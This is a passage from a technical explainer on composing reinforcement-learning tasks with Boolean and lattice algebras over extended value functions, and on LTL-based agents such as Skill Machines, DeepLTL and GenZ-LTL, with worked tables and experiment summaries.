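| Blue | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Blue circle |
| Square | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | Beige square |
| Blue ∨ square | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.4 | Blue circle |
| Blue ∧ square | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Blue square |
| ¬blue | −1.3 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Beige square |
| ¬(blue ∧ square) | −1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Blue circle |
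| Blue or square, but not both | −1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.4 | Blue circle |
| ¬(blue ∨ square) | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | Beige circle |

For "blue and square", the agent takes the smaller of the "blue" and "square" numbers in each column. Only the blue square has a high number in both rows, so it stays at 0.8 and every other object drops below zero. The agent therefore starts the long walk to the blue square, which it would not have done with any of the methods based on ordinary values.

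For "not blue", the blue square gets 0.8 + (−1.3) − 0.8 = −1.3, and the beige square gets 1.8 + (−0.3) − (−0.3) = 1.8. The agent fetches the beige square, which is one step nearer than the beige circle.

"Blue or square, but not both" is the *exclusive or* of the two tasks, written (blue ∨ square) ∧ ¬(blue ∧ square). The agent therefore takes the smaller of the numbers in those two rows. The blue square has 0.8 in the first and −1.3 in the second, so it gets −1.3. The beige circle has −0.4 and 1.7, so it gets −0.4. From this starting point the agent fetches the blue circle, as it does for the ordinary *or*. An observer could tell the two tasks apart only by starting the agent beside the blue square, which it would pick up for "blue or square" and walk past for the exclusive version.

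The last row is the most striking because the agent fetches the beige circle, which neither base task rewards. It can do this only because it learned how to reach the circle while training on those tasks.

Extended values also stop the agent from pacing between the blue circle and the beige square. In the row for "blue and square", the values for those two objects never rise above −0.1, however close the agent gets. The value for the blue square rises by 0.1 with every step towards it, so the agent doesn't turn back.

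### Learning the extended values

Learning each entry separately, as if each goal were its own task, would waste most of the agent's experience. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore modify *Q-learning*, a standard method in which the agent tries an action and moves its estimate of Q a little towards the reward it received plus its estimate of the rewards to follow.

The agent starts with an empty list of goals and adds each end state when it first reaches it. After every step, it updates its estimates for all the goals on the list, so a single step towards the left wall improves its knowledge of the route to every object. When a run ends, the agent uses the real reward to update the entry for the goal it reached, and the penalty N to update the entries for all the others. It doesn't need the goals or the reward function in advance. Most of the time it heads for the goal that currently looks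 best, but occasionally acts at random to explore.

### Four Rooms

The first experiments used Four Rooms, a small grid world of four connected rooms with a goal at the centre of each. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and staying at a goal ends the run. It receives a reward of −0.1 for each step and 2 for a wanted goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent on two base tasks, "top" (either of the two top rooms) and "left" (either of the two left rooms). They chose these with a table of 0s and 1s, in which every goal has a different row and each column becomes a task:

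| Goal | Left | Top |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so a formula can single out any one goal, and formulas joined with *or* can describe any set of goals. The two base tasks are therefore enough to express all 16 goal sets. The agent found optimal routes for combinations including exclusive or and "neither top nor left". The latter sends it to the bottom right room, which neither base task rewards.

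The count of two leaves out the universal and empty tasks, whose values the agent needs for *not*. It can learn them as two extra tasks, or calculate them if it knows the two end rewards, because every entry is the cost of a route plus either 2 or −0.1. (Those two tasks are in fact enough to build all the others, which makes the base tasks redundant.)

With K base tasks, an agent can distinguish up to 2^K goals and so compose up to 2^(2^K) tasks using *and*, *or* and *not*. With *or* alone, it can compose at most 2^K − 1. For two base tasks, these limits are 16 and 3, and for six they are about 18 quintillion and 63. An agent can reach them only if the world contains enough goals.

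Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested a larger version of Four Rooms with 40 goals, including extra ones along the walls. An agent that can use only *or* needs 40 base tasks there, one for each goal. For the Boolean method, they report seven base tasks in the caption to their results, but their formula, which rounds log₂ 40 down and adds one, gives six. Six is enough, because six columns of 0s and 1s can label 64 goals, while five can label only 32. Since 40 goals form only about a trillion goal sets, most of the 18 quintillion formulas on six base tasks are duplicates.

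The formula also gives one too many when the number of goals is a power of two. For the original Four Rooms it gives three, although the experiment used two. *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, 2020), a master's thesis on the same work, rounds the logarithm up instead, which gives the right answer in both cases.

Learning was slower at the start because an extended value function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one. The total for both grew in proportion to the number of tasks, so the difference was a constant factor. The method is therefore a poor choice for an agent that will only have one or two tasks. It saves experience if the agent will receive many, because learning stops once the agent has the base tasks, while an agent that learns every task separately has to keep going.

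### Collecting objects from pixels

In Four Rooms, the agent can store a separate number for every combination of state, goal and action. This is impossible when the state is a picture. For a harder test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used the video game in which van Niekerk and colleagues had tested *or*. The agent sees each state of the game as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels.

They trained one neural network on "blue" and another on "square". Each network receives an image of the current state and an image of a goal, and outputs a value for each action. The agent stores every end state it reaches, and the training procedure draws goal images from that store at random. To combine the tasks, ordinary code outside the networks runs both on each goal image, applies the formulas to their outputs and picks the action with the highest result.

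The three combined tasks were "blue or square", "blue and square" and the exclusive or. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran each of these and the two base tasks 1,000 times from random starting positions. They plot the average returns in a bar chart next to those of an optimal agent, but don't give the numbers, and report that their agent acts optimally in the new tasks without further learning. The comparison with the optimal agent matters because even a perfect agent earns less when fewer objects count as success, so a lower return for "and" than for "or" would not indicate failure.

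The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it applies to the true extended values and a network only estimates them. But when a wanted and an unwanted object are equally far away, their values differ by 2.1, so the network can be quite inaccurate and the agent will still choose the right kind of object. The values of a good step and a wasted one differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. As approximation errors grow, they should therefore cause detours before they lead the agent to the wrong objects.

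The game is a weaker test of *not* than of the other two operations. It uses *not* only in the exclusive or, where each object the agent has to fetch earned a reward in at least one base task. The agent never had to fetch something neither blue nor square, such as a purple circle. The evidence that the method can reach goals that no base task rewards comes from Four Rooms, where the agent stores exact values in a table.

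### Breaking the assumptions

Real tasks rarely meet all the conditions of the theorem, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested cases where they don't hold. In one version of Four Rooms, the agent received a small bonus for being near the task's goals, so rewards no longer differed between tasks only at the end states. In another, a run ended only at the task's goals, and the agent could walk through the others. A third version had both changes. They combined the learned values for all 16 tasks and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. In most tasks, the agent's behaviour was optimal or very close to it, and they report similar results when moves sometimes went in the wrong direction.

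However, the bonus was a mild change. Under their formula it is at most 0.1, the same size as the penalty for each step, so the agent still could not gain reward overall by wandering. The results don't show what would happen with larger rewards along the way.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also relaxed the rules of the video game. There was no pick-up action, the run ended as soon as the agent touched a wanted object, and the objects started in random positions. The agent learned "purple", "blue" and "square", then combined them into "purple or blue", "blue and square" and "blue or square, but not both". They describe its performance as strong, and expect the errors from breaking the assumptions to generally be much smaller than those from using a neural network.

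Nangue Tasse notes in the 2020 thesis that if unwanted objects no longer end the run, the agent doesn't learn how to reach them. A network trained on "blue" in this version has no stored route to a beige circle, and if a task needed one, it would have to come from somewhere else. None of the three combinations in the relaxed game needed such a route, so good results on them are little evidence about negation.

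### Discounted rewards

The thesis also covers tasks in which steps cost nothing, end rewards are zero or more, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step. If the best route to g takes T steps, the extended value is

Q̄_A(s, g, a) = γ^T · r_A(g).

The route now multiplies the reward by γ^T instead of adding to it, but it is still the same for every task. Because γ^T is never negative, the maximum, the minimum and the formula for *not* all work as before.

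Given a contradictory task such as "blue and not blue", every action is now worth zero, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere and no longer hurries to the nearest object to end the run. The entries for unwanted goals are also zero whichever way the agent moves, so the values for "blue" contain no information about how to reach a beige square. When the agent computes "not blue", the route to the beige square comes entirely from the universal task.

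### From Boolean algebra to lattices

Many goals can be met to varying degrees, but the two-reward condition rules them out. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) extends the theory to tasks with arbitrary rewards. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), sets out the same generalisation at length.

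Tasks can be ordered by their rewards. Task A is below task B if A never gives a higher reward than B for any step or outcome. Some tasks can't be compared this way, such as "blue" and "square", because each rewards something that the other doesn't. But any two tasks A and B have a lowest task above them both, called "A or B", which gives the larger of their rewards everywhere. They also have a highest task below them both, called "A and B", which gives the smaller. An ordered collection in which every pair has both of these is called a *lattice*. This definition of *and* and *or* works for any rewards, and also when actions have random results.

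A lattice on its own has no *not*. Defining it requires a highest (universal) task and a lowest task, so that a reward can be reflected between the two. This gives a *De Morgan algebra*, in which two negations cancel out and "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B", but "A or not A" need not be the universal task. The remaining Boolean laws hold if every reward equals that of either the highest or the lowest task.

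| Structure | Condition on rewards | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | None | *and*, *or* |
| De Morgan algebra | Between those of a lowest and a highest task | *and*, *or*, and a *not* that allows halfway cases |
| Boolean algebra | Always equal to one of those two | All the laws of sets |

The doctoral thesis illustrates the difference with a robot arm that moves ten red and ten blue objects in and out of a bin. In the graded version, the reward for "pack the red objects" increases with the number of red objects in the bin at the end, so "not" means taking all the red objects out. If the task is to both pack and not pack the red objects, and likewise the blue ones, the robot does best by leaving exactly half of each in the bin. In the two-reward version, "not" means only that the robot should avoid finishing with all the red objects packed, and the contradictory task rewards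 no outcome.

In English, "don't pack the red ones" could have either the graded or the two-reward reading. A robot that leaves one red object on the table has almost completely failed under the graded reading but fully succeeded under the two-reward reading. The formula for *not* is the same in both, so the designer picks the reading by choosing the rewards, before anyone gives the robot an instruction.

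The negation of a task also depends on which tasks are chosen as the highest and lowest. In one example, the original task is to finish with either all or none of the red objects in the bin. Its negation is to finish with exactly half of them in the bin under one pair of limits, and with all or none of the blue objects in the bin under another. Negating a graded task requires the highest and lowest rewards, just as taking the complement of a goal set requires a list of all the possible goals.

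Nangue Tasse trained the robot separately on each combined reward in these examples, so they show what the formulas mean but don't test zero-shot composition. Zero-shot composition requires a learned value function with an entry for each goal, which the later work calls a *world value function*. In the journal article, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that an agent with this function can solve combined tasks with no further learning, and they test this in the video game and in a task with continuous movement. The lattice defines *and* and *or* for any rewards, but the doctoral thesis gives zero-shot solutions only for tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If a task gives different rewards for what happens along the way, the agent can work out the combined reward but may still have to learn how to obtain it.

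## Reduction to sets of goals, and the limits of exact composition

In the table of extended values for the four-object room, every number matches either the universal task's or the empty task's number in the same column. The row for "blue" has the universal task's numbers for the two blue objects and the empty task's numbers for the two beige ones, and the other rows follow the same pattern. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this always happens in the Boolean task algebra when the world is deterministic. An agent that has learned the universal and empty tasks therefore gains nothing by also learning values for "blue" and "square".

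### From values to sets

A *slice* is the part of an extended value function that concerns a single goal. For example, the slice for the beige square gives the value of every action in every state for an agent that is aiming for the beige square. As the proof of the formulas showed, an extended value is the reward along the route plus the task's reward for the goal, and the route part is the same in every task. Since there are only two possible end rewards, each goal has only two possible slices:

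Q̄_A(s, g, a) = Q̄_U(s, g, a), if g is in the goal set of task A,

Q̄_A(s, g, a) = Q̄_∅(s, g, a), otherwise.

Composition then requires only set operations on goals and a lookup, with no arithmetic on values. The goal set of "a blue object that is not a square" contains only the blue circle, so the agent looks up the blue circle's slice in the universal task and the other three slices in the empty task. This gives −1.3, 1.9, −0.3 and −0.4. The formulas with the minimum and the subtraction give the same four numbers.

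The universal and empty tasks are a convenient pair, but any two tasks work if each goal belongs to exactly one of their goal sets, as with "blue" and "not blue". If the agent knows the end rewards, it needs only one extended value function. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis proves that an agent can convert the values for one goal-reaching task into those for any other by exchanging the end rewards. This also works for graded rewards, although a goal then has more than two possible slices.

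The idea predates the 2026 paper. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman with pointing out the two possible forms in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022), but say that paper did not formalise the point or work out its consequences. The 2024 doctoral thesis, however, states the lookup rule and proves that value functions correspond one to one with goal sets. The 2026 paper mainly adds experiments on what the rule saves and an analysis of random worlds.

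For 16 goals, the original method learns six value functions, one for each of the four base tasks and one each for the universal and empty tasks. The goal-set method learns two value functions, regardless of the number of goals.

The agent still has to find out which objects are blue, but this takes much less experience than learning a value function, which has to encode the route to each object from every position. The agent can collect each object once and note whether the reward was high or low. "Blue" can then be stored as a column of 0s and 1s, one for each object, without a value function of its own. Such a column is easy to keep for a few dozen goals but impractical when there are too many to list.

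### Do extra base tasks help in practice?

In theory, the two methods give the same values once learning is complete. But a partly trained agent has only rough estimates, and a neural network may never learn exact values, so learning more tasks could still help. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this by comparing the methods in several worlds.

They began with grids of 4, 9 and 16 rooms, which had 4, 8 and 16 goals (the middle room of the nine had none). They stopped training after different numbers of runs, from 10 to 5,000 for each value function, and tested the agents on goal sets of every size. Both methods eventually reached the best possible returns, but the goal-set method got there sooner. It also used less training in total, because each function got the same budget and the original method had more functions to learn.

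Their explanation is that taking a minimum or maximum can mix values from unfinished estimates. Once learning is complete, the universal slice for a reachable goal is higher than the empty slice by the same amount everywhere (2.1 in these worlds), so a minimum or maximum always picks a whole slice. Before then, which slice is higher may vary, so the minimum may take one action's value from the first function and the next action's from the second. The result need not describe a sensible route. Looking up whole slices avoids this mixing.

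In the pixel game, they trained four networks, one each for the universal task, the empty task, "blue" and "square". They tested both methods on "blue", "square" and the three combinations from the 2020 experiments. The final returns were similar. With equal training for each network, the original method improved faster, but this advantage disappeared when they counted the training of all its networks. Two of the five tests, "blue" and "square", were base tasks, for which the original method already has networks and needs no composition.

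The last comparison used instructions in temporal logic, which agents followed with a method called Skill Machines (described in the next section). In an office grid, the instructions included delivering coffee without breaking any decorations and visiting four rooms in order. An agent with 13 learned value functions did no better in the end than an agent with two. In a simulation of a robot with continuous movement, an agent with six functions also ended up no better than one with two. Skill Machines already learned only two functions, so in these worlds the goal-set method saved time only when combining them.

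The results with networks are more informative, because no theorem guarantees that two imperfect networks are as good as four or six. The tests were small, with three training runs in the pixel game and two for the robot. In the office, the agents shared learned universal and empty functions, so their results were not independent.

### Why randomness breaks exactness

All of this assumes that the agent can choose where its run ends. Suppose instead that it has three actions. The first leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability and has no penalty. The second always leads to goal 1 and the third always leads to goal 2, but each has a penalty of 0.5. If the task gives a reward of 2 for reaching either goal, the first action is best, because it always yields a total of 2, while the others yield 1.5.

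An extended value function ranks the actions the other way round. If the penalty N for ending at the wrong goal is −42, as in the room, the values are:

| Action | Entry for goal 1 | Entry for goal 2 | Highest entry | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −20 | −20 | −20 | 2 |
| Certain to reach goal 1 | 1.5 | −42.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Certain to reach goal 2 | −42.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Judged by goal 1 alone, the random action fails half the time, and the same is true for goal 2. No entry records that each failure at one goal is a success at the other. Van Niekerk and colleagues' example with red, purple and blue states showed the same problem for ordinary value functions, and extended values do not solve it.

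The lookup still works, because the slice for goal 1 depends on the task only through the reward for goal 1. That slice still equals either the universal slice or the empty slice, and the formulas for *and*, *or* and *not* still return the right slices. But the agent then treats the highest entry as the value of the whole task, and this last step fails. It works in a deterministic world because the best plan always ends at one particular goal, so one of the entries describes it. In a random world, the best plan may leave the choice of goal to chance, and then no single entry describes it.

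A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious. With N at −42 and a reward of −0.1 for each step, the agent in this example would walk more than 200 steps to reach goal 1 for certain rather than take the random action. Setting N to the lowest number the computer can store, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest for deterministic worlds, would make the agent accept almost any detour. But removing the penalty does not solve the problem. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis gives an example with no penalty where, as in the example with coloured states, the action that always succeeds ranks last because it reaches each wanted goal only half the time.

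If the entries are accurate, an agent that follows the highest one earns at least that entry's value on average, because the penalties for other wanted goals exist only in its calculations. In the table, it expects 1.5 and gets 1.5. It loses only the extra reward it could have earned by being willing to end at more than one goal.

### How many plans a random world can require

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that learning a value function for each pair of goals, as well as for each single goal, is not generally enough to repair the method. They describe a world with n goals in which every non-empty set of goals has its own action. The action for a set with k members leads to each member with equal probability and carries a penalty of 0.5/k², so actions for larger sets have smaller penalties.

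Suppose there are three goals, and the task gives a reward of 1 for goals 1 and 2 and 0 for goal 3. The action for {1, 2} always succeeds and has a penalty of 0.125, so its net reward is 0.875. The action for {1} also always succeeds, but its penalty is 0.5, which leaves 0.5. The action for all three goals has a penalty of about 0.06 but fails a third of the time, so its net reward averages 0.61. The best action for {1, 2} is therefore its own, and the same is true for every other non-empty set of goals. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is 7 for three goals and 65,535 for sixteen.

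They conclude that no method can always find the best action by taking the maximum, or a weighted average, of a small collection of value functions. Some special classes of problem do allow this, including some of the linear problems Todorov studied. The proof uses a worst case in which the agent has as many actions as there are goal sets, while the agents in the grid worlds have five. It shows that no general guarantee is possible, but not how often an ordinary random world needs more than a few plans.

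It also does not show that the agent lacks the necessary knowledge. In the three-action example, the entry of −20 is halfway between 2 and −42, so an agent could work out that the random action reaches goal 1 half the time. Nangue Tasse's thesis extends this idea to whole worlds. If the agent treats every state as a possible goal, it can recover the probability of every transition from accurate extended values by solving a system of equations. It could then calculate a new plan for the whole goal set, but Di Ventura and colleagues' strict definition of zero-shot excludes such planning.

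### The approximate guarantees of 2022

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman had already given a weaker guarantee for random worlds in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*. Their agent receives tasks one after another, without a formula for any of them. It records which end states give the high reward, then looks for a formula that produces the same goal set from tasks it already knows. If it finds one, it composes the values of those tasks. Otherwise it learns the new task, starting from the closest composition.

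In the form given in the doctoral thesis, the guarantee is that the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) · ((m + k) · R_Δ + ε).

Here γ is the discount factor, R_Δ is the difference between the two end rewards and ε is the largest error in the learned values. The number m is 0 if the agent's formula matches the task and 1 if it does not. The number k is 0 if the task has a single wanted goal and 1 if it has several.

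With the right formula and a single wanted goal, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), so perfect values give perfect behaviour even in a random world. With several wanted goals, the bound is too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.95, steps carry no penalty and the end rewards are 0 and 1, it allows a shortfall of 40 even when the values are perfect, although no agent could fall short by more than 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the problem in the three-action example cannot arise.

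For deterministic worlds, the thesis gives a much tighter result. If the formula is right, the error in the composed values is at most ε, whatever the number of wanted goals. (This assumes the version of *not* described below, which does not enlarge errors.)

### Slipping, and errors in "not"

Randomness in practice is often milder than in these constructed examples. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had found in Four Rooms that composition can still work well when moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated this kind of test in the grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, varying the probability of a wrong move from 0 to 0.5. They retrained every value function for each probability and tested up to 682 goal sets in each grid.

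At low slip probabilities, both methods stayed close to the best possible return. At higher ones, both fell below it, the original method by more. This is an easier test than the three-action example, because the "stay" action that collects a goal never slips. A slip may move the agent off course, but it never makes the agent end its run at the wrong goal, so aiming for one goal at a time loses little return. The results are therefore better evidence about errors in the learned values than about the theoretical problem.

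Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that *not* is the main reason for the difference between the methods. The minimum and maximum always return one of their inputs, but *not* adds two learned values and subtracts a third, so it can combine the errors of all three. Suppose the agent is computing "not blue" for the beige square, and each learned value is wrong by 0.4:

| | True value | Learned value |
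|---|---|---|
| Universal task | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Empty task | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Blue | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Not blue | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The result is wrong by 1.2, three times the original error. The doctoral thesis proves that this is the worst case. If every learned value is within ε of the correct value, taking the minimum or maximum gives an error of at most ε, and applying *not* gives an error of at most 3ε.

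Longer formulas do not raise this limit. Each *not* can always be moved inwards until it applies to a single base task, and the same rule holds for the learned values. The learned value of each base task or negated base task is then wrong by at most 3ε, and taking minimums and maximums cannot make the error larger. However, a long formula gives the agent more chances to encounter a bad value.

The results in the largest grid fit this explanation. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof grouped the tasks by the share of base tasks in the formula that had a *not* in front of them. The table shows how much higher the average return was with goal sets than with the original method:

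| Share negated | Observations | No slipping | Slip probability 0.2 | Slip probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 2.34 |

When half of all moves go wrong, the advantage grows steadily with the share of negation. In the last group it exceeds the reward for reaching a wanted goal, though that group has only seven observations. The grid with eight goals shows the same trend at this slip probability. The grid with four goals has too few tasks to show a clear trend.

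Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis describes another way to reduce the error in *not*. Instead of subtracting, the agent checks whether the learned value for "blue" is closer to the universal value or the empty value, then returns the other one. In the example above, −0.7 is closer to 0.1 than to 2.2, so the agent returns 2.2, which is wrong by only 0.4. This keeps the error within ε as long as the learned values are accurate enough to identify the right slice. With end rewards of 2 and −0.1, they always are if their errors are no more than about 0.5. In effect, the agent infers the goal set from the values and then does the lookup, one entry at a time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared goal sets only with the subtracting version, so it is unclear how much of the goal sets' advantage this simpler change would also have achieved.

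Goal sets lost their advantage in the pixel game, where the two methods earned nearly identical returns at every slip probability. Both stayed below the best possible return. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the similar returns to the simplicity of the tasks, since only one of the five, the exclusive or, uses *not*.

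## Agents that work from a logical formula

The Boolean task algebra covers goals that depend only on where a run ends. "Bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration" also depends on what happens along the way, because the agent must get the coffee and then reach the office, without breaking a decoration at any point. For goals like this, researchers have built agents that combine a program that works through the logic with a learned policy or value function that chooses actions.

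### From a formula to an automaton

Most of these agents take their goals in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Besides ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always"), LTL has X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The formula ¬a U b means that b happens at some point and that a does not happen before it. The coffee task is

◇(coffee ∧ X◇office) ∧ □¬decoration.

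Here "coffee", "office" and "decoration" are *propositions*, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A *labelling function* gives the propositions that are true in the current state. The LTL methods below all assume this function is provided, so their agents don't have to learn to recognise a decoration.

Standard software can turn the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as propositions become true. The coffee task has four states:

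| Automaton state | What leads onward | What leads to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reaching the coffee | Hitting a decoration |
| Has coffee | Reaching the office | Hitting a decoration |
| Finished | – | – |
| Failed | Nothing | – |

The automaton serves as the agent's memory. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) explain in *DeepLTL* that a policy needs only the states of the world and the automaton, because the automaton's state contains everything relevant about the past.

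The translation also simplifies *not*. "Never break a decoration" becomes an arrow into a failed state with no way out, so the learned part of the agent needs only a list of events to bring about and events to avoid. The automaton also distinguishes exclusion goals from prohibitions. Walking onto wood leaves the automaton in the same state if the task is to get something other than wood, but moves it to the failed state if the task is never to touch wood.

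Some tasks have no end, such as going back and forth between a blue and a green region while avoiding yellow, written □◇blue ∧ □◇green ∧ □¬yellow. These require a *Büchi automaton*, in which an infinite run succeeds if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. "Eventually stay in the green region forever" is harder because nothing observable marks when the stay begins. One kind of Büchi automaton solves this by letting the agent choose when to jump to another automaton state, after which leaving the green region counts as failure.

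### Skill Machines

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) combines an automaton with extended value functions. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a button, a cylinder and a blue region, and must now reach the button without entering the blue region. Its skill for reaching the button won't work if the shortest route goes through the blue region. Training a separate skill for every combination of things to reach and avoid would take far too long.

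The solution is to add a record of violations to the state. Some propositions serve as *constraints*, which a task may require the agent to keep true or keep false throughout. If the agent starts outside the blue region and then enters it, "blue" is marked as changed in the record, and the mark stays after the agent leaves. An extra action lets the agent declare a skill finished. The end state then consists of the propositions true at that moment, together with the record.

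Reaching the button without entering the blue region and reaching it by way of that region are therefore two different end states. The prohibition is now the complement of a goal set, which the Boolean algebra can handle. This makes the set of goals larger. With five propositions and five constraints there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end states, although many are impossible because no object is both blue and purple.

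For the coffee task, the whole method works as follows:

1. Before any formula arrives, the agent learns extended values for the universal and empty tasks. It gets a skill for each proposition and constraint by looking up the right entries in these two.
2. A program translates the formula into a *reward machine*, an automaton that gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
3. The program plans on this machine, without using the environment, to give each arrow a value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the arrow for reaching the office is worth 1, the arrow for reaching the coffee is worth 0.9, and the arrows to the failed state are worth 0.
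4. In each machine state, the program takes the arrow with the highest value as the thing to reach and the arrows worth 0 as constraints. At the start this gives "coffee, and no violation involving decorations".
5. The program combines the skills for these with the minimum, the maximum and the formula for *not*. The agent acts on the result until the machine changes state, then clears its record of violations and switches to the next skill.

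Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent will always complete the task without breaking a constraint if outcomes are deterministic and the agent can satisfy every arrow's condition from anywhere. The route may not be the shortest. For example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee even if another one is closer to the office.

They tested this in a grid of 120 cells with coffee, mail, an office, four rooms and some decorations. The agent trained its skills once, for 100,000 steps, and then performed close to optimally on four tasks without further learning. The longest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while there were people in the office, then patrol the rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning, trained directly on this task, failed to learn it in 400,000 steps.

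Nangue Tasse and colleagues also used a version of the pixel game in which objects reappear after the agent collects them. Returns were again close to optimal on average, but errors in the learned skills accumulated and sometimes caused failures on the tasks with the hardest constraints. One of these tasks was to keep picking up blue objects or squares, but never blue squares. They report average returns rather than violation rates, so it's unclear how often the agent picked up a blue square and how often it got stuck.

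Two further experiments violated the assumption that everything is reachable. In one, the agent could not leave a particular coffee location after entering it. The agent always went to the nearest coffee, so it was trapped whenever it started near that location.

The other task was to go to the office, but not before getting coffee: ◇office ∧ (¬office U coffee). The quickest way to satisfy this formula is to be at the coffee and the office at the same moment, so the reward machine has an arrow straight from start to finish, and the planning step gives that arrow the highest value. But no cell contains both, and the planning step uses only the formula, which has no information about which combinations exist. The agent therefore pursued an impossible goal and failed completely. Further training in the environment solved both problems, but the method was then no longer zero-shot.

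### Training on things to reach and avoid

Another approach trains a single policy that takes a description of the task as input. In LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021), a network receives the whole formula as a syntax tree. After each event, a program shortens the formula to the part still to be done. For example, once the agent has the coffee, ◇(coffee ∧ X◇office) becomes ◇office. The network has to learn what every operator means from the training formulas, and the method does not cover tasks without an end.

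DeepLTL leaves the operators to the automaton. At test time, a program searches the automaton for every path that leads to success, and writes each path as a *reach-avoid sequence*

((A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …).

A₁⁺ contains the combinations of true propositions that move the automaton one step along the path, and A₁⁻ contains those that would move it off the path. Each later pair does the same for a later step. Jackermeier and Abate train the policy on random sequences of such pairs and never on formulas, so every formula at test time is new to it.

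If the automaton has several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value. For example, the task (◇green ∨ ◇yellow) ∧ □¬blue has two sequences, one for reaching green and one for reaching yellow, both while avoiding blue. If a blue region lies in front of the green one, the sequence for green should have a lower value, so the agent goes to yellow. This applies the maximum rule for *or* to sequences instead of goals, and it has the same weakness in random worlds.

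Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, go further and give the policy only the current step. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains on single subgoals, each with one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid. This is difficult because the number of possible subgoals grows very quickly with the number of propositions. A plain code for a subgoal needs one digit for each proposition and another for each combination of propositions, or 20 digits for four propositions and 1,034 for ten.

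They avoid this by merging the agent's sensor readings. In one of their test worlds, a robot has a distance sensor for each colour, which measures how far away that colour is in every direction. Once the subgoal is fixed, a program gives the policy the readings for the colour to reach, labelled "reach". For the colours to avoid, it takes the smallest distance in each direction and labels the result "avoid". The policy never receives the colours themselves, so it treats "reach blue, avoid green and yellow" and "reach magenta, avoid blue" as the same problem with different distances.

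This works only if every proposition has the same kind of sensor and there is a sensible way to merge the readings. With four colours that never overlap, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals with a colour to reach, and training draws on all of them. The policy therefore has nothing new to interpret at test time, however long the formula is, and all the generalisation to new formulas comes from the program that builds the automaton.

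Guo and colleagues compared the methods in a 7-by-7 grid with letters in random places and in the world of coloured regions, training each method for 15 million steps. They ran each of 16 unseen formulas 500 times. One fairly simple formula, ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ ◇green), means that the agent must reach blue before it touches magenta or yellow, and then reach green. In the table, "violated" means the agent did something that made success impossible. The remaining runs ended without a result.

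| Test formulas | DeepLTL succeeded | DeepLTL violated | GenZ-LTL succeeded | GenZ-LTL violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, four simpler | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Letters, four harder | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Regions, four simpler | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| Regions, four harder | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

LTL2Action succeeded in 62% of runs on the simpler letter formulas and 24% on the harder ones. With coloured regions, it succeeded in 57% of runs on the simpler formulas and between 3% and 36% on the harder ones, depending on the formula. Guo and colleagues attribute these results, and DeepLTL's smaller decline, to how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. DeepLTL had trained only on sequences up to a certain length, and the harder formulas needed longer ones.

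DeepLTL did badly on one formula, which the averages don't show. The formula ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ ◇(green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))) changes what is forbidden from one stage to the next. For example, the agent must first avoid yellow and later reach it. DeepLTL violated the formula in 12% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 1%.

### Enforcing a prohibition

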